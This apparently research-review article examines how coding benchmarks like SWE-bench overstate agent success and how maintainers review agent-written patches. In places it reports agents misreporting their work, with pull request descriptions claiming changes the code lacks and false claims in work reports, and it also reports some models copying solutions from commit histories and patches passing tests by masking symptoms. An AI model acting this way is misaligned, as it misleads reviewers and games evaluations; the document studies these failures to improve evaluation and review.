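In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found a false reference that no test exercised, in a patch the agent CodeStory wrote for sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The patch catches an exception named `SympifyError`, which is not defined where the patch uses it. Python evaluates the name after `except` only if the `try` block raises an exception, and none of the tests triggered one, so SWE-bench counted the task as resolved. A linter that reports undefined names could have found this fault without running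 the code.

### Passing patches that are wrong

The sympy patch was one of 877 that Wang and colleagues studied, all of which had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the tools CodeStory, Learn-by-Interact and OpenHands. SWE-bench scores a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the team also ran the projects' other test files, 68 patches (7.8%) failed, not counting failures that concerned only coding style.

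In one of these, CodeStory had to make Django encode session data in an older format. The patch was repository-inconsistent code. It passed the benchmark's tests but failed another test that Django already had, apparently because the existing function `_legacy_decode` could not read the new output.

To find mistakes that no existing test covers, the team built PatchDiff, which compares an agent's patch with the reference patch. It traces which functions lead to the changed code, gives GPT-4o mini both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times per patch and discards those with inconsistent results. It found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference patch.

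A difference is not always an error, because the issue may not specify the behaviour. Wang and colleagues reviewed 77 of the patches that PatchDiff had flagged. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify enough. From this sample they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points. The true share could be higher, since the estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong and PatchDiff may miss some differences.

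In one of the 22, CodeStory's patch passed the tests by removing a symptom of the bug without fixing its cause. With evaluation switched off, sympy's check for imaginary coordinates rejected an ordinary point because the function `im()` returned a value that Python treats as true, whatever the coordinate. The developers corrected the check. CodeStory's patch skipped it when evaluation was off, so sympy would then accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

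Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 broke something else and 6 fixed only part of the problem. The undefined `SympifyError` is the only false reference the paper describes among them. This fits the evidence that ordinary bugs outnumber false references, but the paper's categories do not separate invented behaviour from other faulty logic.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built *UTBoost* to strengthen the benchmark's tests. GPT-4o reads the issue and the developers' tests, narrows down where a new test belongs, from files to functions to lines, and writes the test. UTBoost then runs the new tests on both the reference patch and the agent's patch. If the results differ, two of the researchers judge whether the original tests were insufficient.

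Researchers found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. One comes from seaborn, a plotting library, where a function that fits a curve had to handle missing data. In the original test, the x and y values were missing from the same rows. IBM's agent dropped missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the remaining columns had different lengths. A new test with missing values only in the x column exposed the mistake.

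Yu and colleagues report 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had marked as passing. The new tests exposed some of them, and repairing the parser that reads test results from the log exposed others. The parser had misread some entries, such as those spread over several lines.

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with insufficient tests | 23 | 26 |
| Wrong patches found by the new tests | 170 | 92 |
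| Wrong patches found by the repaired parser | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches found by either | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

Thirteen of the tasks are in both benchmarks. Many agents had nearly equal scores, so small changes in score could cause large changes in rank. On Verified, the leader fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, so they now share first place. UTBoost can check only tasks that at least one agent has passed. The leaderboards date from December 2024.

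In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) manually compared 251 passing patches by SWE-agent and GPT-4 with the reference patches. They judged 32 incorrect and 37 incomplete. Another 9 (3.59%) changed different files or functions from the reference patch. For one matplotlib issue, the agent edited `cbook.py` while the developers edited `_axes.py`. None of the nine was in SWE-bench Lite or Verified.

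Aleithan and colleagues treat all nine as wrong and describe the changed code as unrelated to the issue. Kim and colleagues found successful patches that fixed a bug in another file, so a different location alone would not prove a patch wrong, and a test of behaviour is better evidence.

Altogether, *SWE-Bench+* attributes 31% of the passing patches to weak tests. Aleithan's thesis (2025) revised this to 24.7%, and to 17% for the tasks in Verified. Wang and colleagues estimated a lower share, 11%, perhaps because they left undecided cases out of the count, although the two teams also studied different agents. The reviewers in both studies were researchers, not the projects' maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports maintainers' verdicts.

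### Correct patches that fail

The opposite error occurs when hidden tests require something that the issue does not mention. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce a particular implementation | 35.5% |
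| Tests check functions that the task does not describe | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 of 500 tasks that OpenAI audited, which it selected because o3 had trouble with them. The figure corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. In 2025, Brand and Denain estimated an error rate of 5–10% after checking 40 difficult tasks.

A task from pylint, a Python linter, shows how a correct patch can fail. The task is to make pylint's diagram tool read type hints. The developers put part of their solution in a new function, `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by that name. The issue does not mention this function. If an agent solves the problem without it, the tests fail with the message `cannot import name 'get_annotation'`.

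The missing name is in the test, so the agent has invented nothing, even though the error message looks like evidence of a false reference. A researcher who counts fabrications from errors in test logs would have to exclude such cases. Reading the repository more carefully would not have helped the agent, because the name did not exist there yet.

In another task, the developers' change to a sympy function fixed three issues. The description given to the agent covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the others.

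An agent can still pass such a task if it guesses or remembers the missing detail. The tests for one Django task require an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced this parameter around the version used in the task. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve, yet the top score on Verified listed by Vals AI is 97%. A model with that score must have passed most of the flawed tasks, and it may have relied more on memory than on reading the repository.

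### Where the two benchmarks stand

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but later in 2026 it audited Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one review, Codex agents ran tests and inspected the repositories before a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4%). In the other, five engineers examined each task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). Tasks that the filter had not flagged received neither review, so there may be more broken tasks.

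Many of the flaws make correct patches fail. Some tests enforce details that the description leaves out, even though Deng and colleagues had added the names of new functions and classes to prevent this. Some descriptions contradict the tests. Other tests check too little and let incomplete patches pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose this last problem more often than any other. The corresponding figure in the review by agents was 4.1%.

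Broken tasks do not always lower a model's score. The best result on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, in some cases because the tests require the exact class name the developers used. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

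OpenAI now recommends neither benchmark and calls for new ones written for the purpose by experienced developers. The research organisation Epoch AI still documents how it runs SWE-bench Verified, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed".

These audits also mean that researchers who assign a cause to every failed run on Verified will assign one to some correct patches. The problem gets worse as models improve, because flawed tasks can make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

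### Tests that agents write themselves

Agents check their work with the project's existing tests and with any they write. If an agent bases both the code and the test on the same false belief, the test can pass even though the code is wrong.

Mocks make this especially easy. A mock is a stand-in for a real object, and programmers use one to test code without, for example, a live database. Python's `Mock` accepts a call to any ordinary method name:

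```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

def test_active_user():
    store = Mock()
    store.find_by_email.return_value = Mock(active=True)
    assert active_user(store, "ann@example.com") is not None
```

This test passes for the version of `active_user` that calls `store.find_by_email(email)`, even though the real `Store` has no such method. `Mock` created the method when the test first accessed it, so the call succeeds and the agent sees the test pass.

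An autospec restores the check by building the stand-in from the real class:

```python
from unittest.mock import Mock, create_autospec

def test_active_user():
    store = create_autospec(Store, instance=True)
    store.find_by_email.return_value = Mock(active=True)
    assert active_user(store, "ann@example.com") is not None
```

Python now raises an AttributeError on the second line of the test because `Store` does not define `find_by_email`. An autospec also copies each method's signature, so a call to `store.find` with the outdated argument `strict=False` raises a TypeError. The simpler `Mock(spec=Store)` checks method names but not arguments.

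An autospec omits attributes that a class creates only when the program makes an object, so it may reject a real attribute. It also does not run the real method. If the test sets `store.find.return_value` to an active account, `store.find(email)` returns that account for any address, regardless of capitalization. Catching a capitalization mistake requires a test with a real `Store`.

In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) measured how often agents use mocks. They analysed 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. They identified agents' commits by their listed authors and co-authors. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits.

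Part of this gap comes from the projects agents work in. The next table compares commits within the same repositories, using the median share of test commits that added mocks.

| Repositories | Agents | Others | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–49 agent commits | 27% | 24% | Negligible |
| At least 50 agent commits | 36% | 28% | Small |

Agents therefore seem to use mocks somewhat more than other contributors to the same projects. Some of those contributors may have used an agent without crediting it, which would hide some of the difference.

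The study does not measure how many mocks conceal false references. Hora and Robbes searched for identifiers that contain words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". This method does not show whether the real object has the mocked method or whether the test used an autospec. They recommend adding guidance on mocks to agents' instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md`. That guidance could include a rule to use autospecs in Python.

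### What an evaluation should publish

An evaluation that reports only the share of tasks resolved does not measure fabrication. To measure it, other researchers need at least the patches, and Yu and colleagues had to leave out agents whose developers had not released theirs. Researchers also need the full trajectories to distinguish invented behaviour from ordinary bugs.

The evaluation should also check every file, name and argument a patch uses against the repository, the installed libraries and the patch itself. It should report how many references are false and how many patches contain one. It should separately count references the checker cannot resolve, such as names a program creates while it runs. Epoch AI removes only the history after each issue, to stop models from copying the fix, so an evaluation with its setup could still search the earlier history for outdated names.

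Comparing a patch's behaviour with that of the reference patch can find faults that a reference check misses, but the results should remain separate from the pass rate. Brand and Denain warn that a test that only the reference patch can pass makes a task harder or even impossible. Wang and colleagues could not decide on two-thirds of the differing patches they reviewed, so the published results need a category for behaviour that the issue leaves open.

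The table shows the results of these checks on four versions of `active_user`, using the single test from the start of this section. A correct version is the reference.

| What the agent wrote | Test | Reference check | Behavioural comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| `store.find_by_email(email)` | Fails | No such method | Fails for every address |
| `store.log_missing(email)` in the untested branch | Passes | No such method | Differs for unknown addresses |
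| `return user`, with no check for closed accounts | Passes | No fault | Differs for closed accounts |
| `store.find(email)` | Passes | No fault | Differs for addresses with capitals or outer spaces |

Evaluations should also include unfamiliar repositories and report the results for those repositories separately. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), the best combination of agent and model resolved 22.96% of tasks from projects in the original SWE-bench and 18.89% of tasks from other projects, even though the latter were smaller on average. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, and pass rates do not show whether agents invented more names in the less familiar projects.

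## Reviewing code written by agents

In most projects, a patch that passes the tests still needs a maintainer's approval to be merged. In a 2026 study, maintainers rejected about half of the passing patches that agents had written, even after adjusting for how strictly the same maintainers judged human work. Some of the rejected patches had faults that the tests missed, while others worked but did not meet the project's standards.

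### Maintainers' verdicts on passing patches

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published the study in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from pytest and the documentation tool Sphinx. They reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches, and METR used the other 31 to check whether the tests reject good patches.

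The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had already merged. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, although they rated the average one as 90% of the way to an acceptable state. METR takes this as a sign that the final details are partly a matter of personal judgement. It therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

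Across the five models, the adjusted score based on maintainers' verdicts was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the one based on tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The gap appeared in all three projects.

METR also estimated the length of task that each model completes half the time, measured by how long a human would need.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Task length, judged by tests | Task length, judged by maintainers |
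|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual values are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. METR treats only the large gap between the last two columns as a firm result.

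The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch failed to fix the issue, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

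None of these reasons is specific to fabricated code. A call to a missing method in an untested branch, like the earlier `store.log_missing(email)`, would presumably count as a functional fault. Maintainers can also reject a patch that isn't wrong. Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong, and the maintainers probably rejected a larger share partly because their standard was stricter.

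METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. Other conditions favoured the agents, as METR removed their leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The study also used only one harness, and the newest model it tested dates from 2025.

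The comparison of scores assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. In METR's check, valid work had failed the tests on 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit suggests that faulty tests are more common than that, so the assumption may be too strict. The assumption does not affect the verdicts on patches that passed.

### Working code that does not fit the project

Agents often fix a bug in a different way from the project's developers. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents Through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Pujar and colleagues (2025) compared 192 successful patches by Agentless and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the reference patches. A language model judged 28% of the pairs identical apart from layout and comments, 7% identical apart from names or values, and 51% similar with some statements changed. The remaining 14% had little in common.

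The researchers read 12 of the dissimilar pairs. The agents tended to add a condition or change a call in one place, while the developers more often restructured the code or edited several places. A small edit can be the better choice, but it can also leave the same fault elsewhere.

However, agents do not always write less code than developers. In one astropy task, a class's error message named the wrong attribute as missing. The developers deleted the code that raised the error and called Python's built-in lookup instead. An agent rewrote the method with several layers of checks and fallbacks. Both patches resolved the issue, but the agent's leaves the project with more code to maintain.

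To measure duplication, *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project. The researchers used a language model to represent each function as a list of numbers, then compared every new function with those already in the project. Each pull request received the similarity score of its closest match. Scores averaged 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for humans. This gap does not mean that agents duplicate code nearly twice as often, because similar functions are not always duplicates and the averages may also depend on how often each group adds functions.

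Huang and colleagues found that reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were, if anything, less negative in tone than their comments on human pull requests. They suggest that plausible code makes reviewers less wary. But they measured tone with a tool trained on general English, and a polite comment may still point out duplicated code.

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reuse existing code. Its benchmark has 75 chains of five tasks in well-known Python libraries. Each task starts a new session, but the agent's earlier code stays in the project. The reference solution calls certain existing functions, and the reuse rate is the share of these that the agent's code also calls.

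Depending on the model and harness, agents reused 49% to 76% of the library functions and 67% to 86% of their own earlier ones. They had opened at least 98.9% of their own functions, so they often rewrote code they had just read. A solution can be sound without calling the same functions as the reference solution, but the researchers also counted cases where an agent skipped a function and repeated most of its logic. By the fifth task, 50.8% of the chains contained at least one such copy, up from 13.8% after the first.

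This increase shows how quickly copies accumulate when nobody removes them. It does not show that agents duplicate more as a project grows, because the count is cumulative. Even a steady 13.8% chance per task would produce at least one copy in about 52% of chains after five tasks.

Agents also increasingly called library functions without reading them first. On average, they opened 83.6% of the relevant library functions during the first task but only 35.4% during the fifth, while the share they called hardly fell. By then, they called at least a quarter of the functions without having opened them in that session. Ma and colleagues think the agents copied these calls from their own earlier code. An agent that copies a call can get the function's name and arguments right but still be wrong about what it does.

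Human contributors also overlook existing code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. On a pull request to the Phoenix project, for example, a reviewer recommended a function from a file the agent had not touched. The true share is probably higher, because the study's automatic method misses many references. The study found a similar pattern in human pull requests from the same repositories, with no robust difference specific to agents.

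### Agent pull requests on GitHub

Benchmark studies miss much of what happens when agents contribute to live projects. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Maintainers had merged 71.5%.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |
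| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |

Codex accounts for about two-thirds of the sample, and without it the merge rate is 51%. The rates are not a ranking of the agents by quality, because users give them different tasks and projects. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes. Also, as Farrag notes, many agents' pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works on the project. Some of the merges may therefore have had little independent review.

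Ehsani and colleagues also looked for the main reason behind each of 600 rejections. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 on the first 100, then divided up the rest.

| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human response | 228 |
| Another pull request covered the same work | 142 |
| Failed build or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature, wrong branch or otherwise unsuitable | 46 |
| Incorrect implementation | 19 |
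| Incomplete implementation | 15 |
| Ignored instructions or licence problems | 13 |
| No longer accessible | 38 |

Only 19 of the 600 (3%) fell under "incorrect implementation". This is a poor measure of how often the code was wrong, because nobody had reviewed the largest group, and failed builds and tests were counted separately. A patch that calls a missing function would often be counted as a failed build or test.

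Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, read 326 unmerged bug fixes from the same dataset. They too found that the most common reasons the fixes weren't merged were failed tests and fixes already made elsewhere. An agent that reads only the repository can't see that someone else has an open pull request for the same issue.

### Descriptions that misstate the change

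A reviewer usually reads the description of a pull request before the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked whether the two match in 23,247 pull requests, again from that dataset. They scored each one by a formula:

s = 0.3 · s_s + 0.4 · s_f + 0.3 · s_t

Here s_s measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change, s_f whether the pull request changes the types of file the description mentions, and s_t whether the wording fits the type of task. A description that claims new tests gets a low s_f if no test file has changed. The researchers counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch.

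By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were seriously wrong. On 600 hand-labelled cases, 74% of the flagged descriptions were real mismatches, and the method found 55% of all mismatches. If those rates held for the whole sample, the true share would be about 2.4%. This is only a rough correction because the hand-labelled cases were not a simple random sample.

Two annotators then sorted 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that the code did not contain, another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or generic text.

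The mismatch rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch, compared with 80.0% of the others. More than half of the mismatches came from Copilot, and maintainers merged only 3.4% of those. The researchers advise reviewers to look for empty changes and markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), so many of these pull requests may have been unfinished drafts. Abandoned drafts would rarely be accepted even if no reviewer felt misled.

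*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more favourable to agents. On two language-model measures of similarity, their descriptions matched their code slightly better than people's descriptions matched theirs. But these scores mostly reflect whether the description and the code concern the same subject, and one false sentence in a long description would barely change them.

Neither method tests claims about behaviour. If an agent writes that `active_user` now rejects closed accounts, the description may name the right function and file even though the code doesn't make that check. Yang, He and colleagues found a much higher rate of false or unsupported claims in agents' work reports, which suggests that a detailed review would find more errors than the formula does.

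### How reviewers have responded

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of the respondents, 64.9% reported lower initial trust in AI-written ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them.

| Response | Human-written | AI-written |
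|---|---|---|
| Blocks approval if doubts remain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Accepts own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Pauses the review if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents said they relied less on test coverage for AI-written code and more often chose to rewrite part of the logic themselves as a check. In an experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite, 385 developers decided whether to accept short code revisions labelled as human- or AI-written. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

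Some projects have adopted policies on AI assistance. According to the research that Rahman and colleagues review, these policies generally allow it but require contributors to disclose it and a human to take responsibility. Projects with such policies see more disclosure and longer review discussions. Maintainers also ask for smaller changes. Ehsani and colleagues quote a rejection that reads, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs".

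A disclosure rule gives the reviewer someone to question, but it doesn't show whether the code is right. The reviewer still has to read the functions that the patch calls if the contributor has not.

### An order of review

Given how agents go wrong, reviewers could check their patches in order, from the most mechanical step to the one that needs the most judgement.

1. Resolve every file, name, argument and package in the patch against the project and its installed libraries.
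2. Search the trajectory for each function that the agent changed or called, and confirm that the agent opened its definition. If there is no trajectory, read the definitions directly.
3. Reproduce the issue without using the agent's own script or tests. A new test should fail on the old code for the reason given in the issue, then pass on the patched code.
4. Match each claim in the description to lines in the patch, and look for changes that the description omits.
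5. Judge whether the logic meets the requirement, belongs in that part of the project and repeats anything that already exists.

A call to `store.find_by_email(email)` would fail at the first step because the method doesn't exist. A call to `store.find(email)` would pass that step, but the second step might show that the agent never read `find`. At the third step, a test address with a capital letter would expose the mistake. A missing check for closed accounts could go unnoticed until the last step if the reviewer tested only an active account.

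The tests of StateMirror support the first step, but they covered commands in agents' runs and do not show how much time the step saves a reviewer.

Evidence for the second step is indirect. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Agents that took more steps before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (correlation 0.68). But stronger models may both read more and write better code, so the result does not show that checking what an agent read helps a reviewer find faults. A complete reading record also does not guarantee that the agent used what it read, since the agents in the reuse benchmark often ignored functions they had opened.

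Independent reproduction of the bug has the best support. The earlier studies of weak tests found that new tests can expose wrong patches that the original ones let through. Ceka and colleagues' experiments show why a reviewer shouldn't rely on the agent's own test. For one Django issue, 13 of 15 tests generated at the most predictable setting failed because of a missing module. A test like that fails on the old code whether or not the bug is there, so it can look like a successful reproduction, and the reviewer needs to read the error message as well as the result.

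For the fourth step, Gong and colleagues tested an automatic score rather than having reviewers compare descriptions with code by hand. Their quick checks for empty changes, very short descriptions and template text are sensible but have not been tested in practice.

The last step depends on human judgement, which can fail, as the experiment on complex revisions shows. A plausible patch in the wrong part of a project is especially hard to spot. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 12 tasks that no agent had solved, although each needed a fix of at most ten lines in one file. In ten of the tasks, they traced the failure to the agents' poor judgement about where or how broadly to make the change.

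In one of the 12 tasks, matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution on some screens, and saving and reloading the figure doubled it again. The developers added three lines to make matplotlib save the original value. The best agent instead tried to stop the doubling by editing four display files. Some of the tasks may have had flawed tests, but this one shows why a reviewer should ask where a wrong value comes from before checking how the patch handles it.

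The order of the five steps is based on reasoning. None of these studies tested the steps together or compared them with an ordinary review that took the same time.

### Whether small changes need close review

Automated checks might make close human review unnecessary for small changes. Agents do best on simple fixes. Of the patches for the easiest issues that Ceka and colleagues compared, 39% matched the developers' version apart from layout and comments, and only 8% had little in common with it. Human review is also scarce and inconsistent. Many agent pull requests receive none, and METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had previously merged. A reference checker and a good test suite apply the same standard to every change, so reviewers could focus on larger ones.

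But METR's tasks were small too. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, and the maintainers still rejected many agent patches that had passed the tests. The version of `active_user` that returns closed accounts differs from the correct one by only part of a line. A reviewer who accepts duplicate helpers one small patch at a time may also never notice how many the project has.

The maintainers reviewed the code without their projects' automated checks, and a linter might have caught some of the style problems they complained about. It is unclear how many rejections better automation would have prevented, but no tool could have prevented those that depended on a requirement nobody had written into a test.

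Small size is therefore a poor reason to skip review. A better reason is that the checks cover everything the change is supposed to do. They might for an update to generated files or a renaming that a type checker can follow completely. They rarely do for a bug fix, even a one-line fix, because the bug got past the existing tests.
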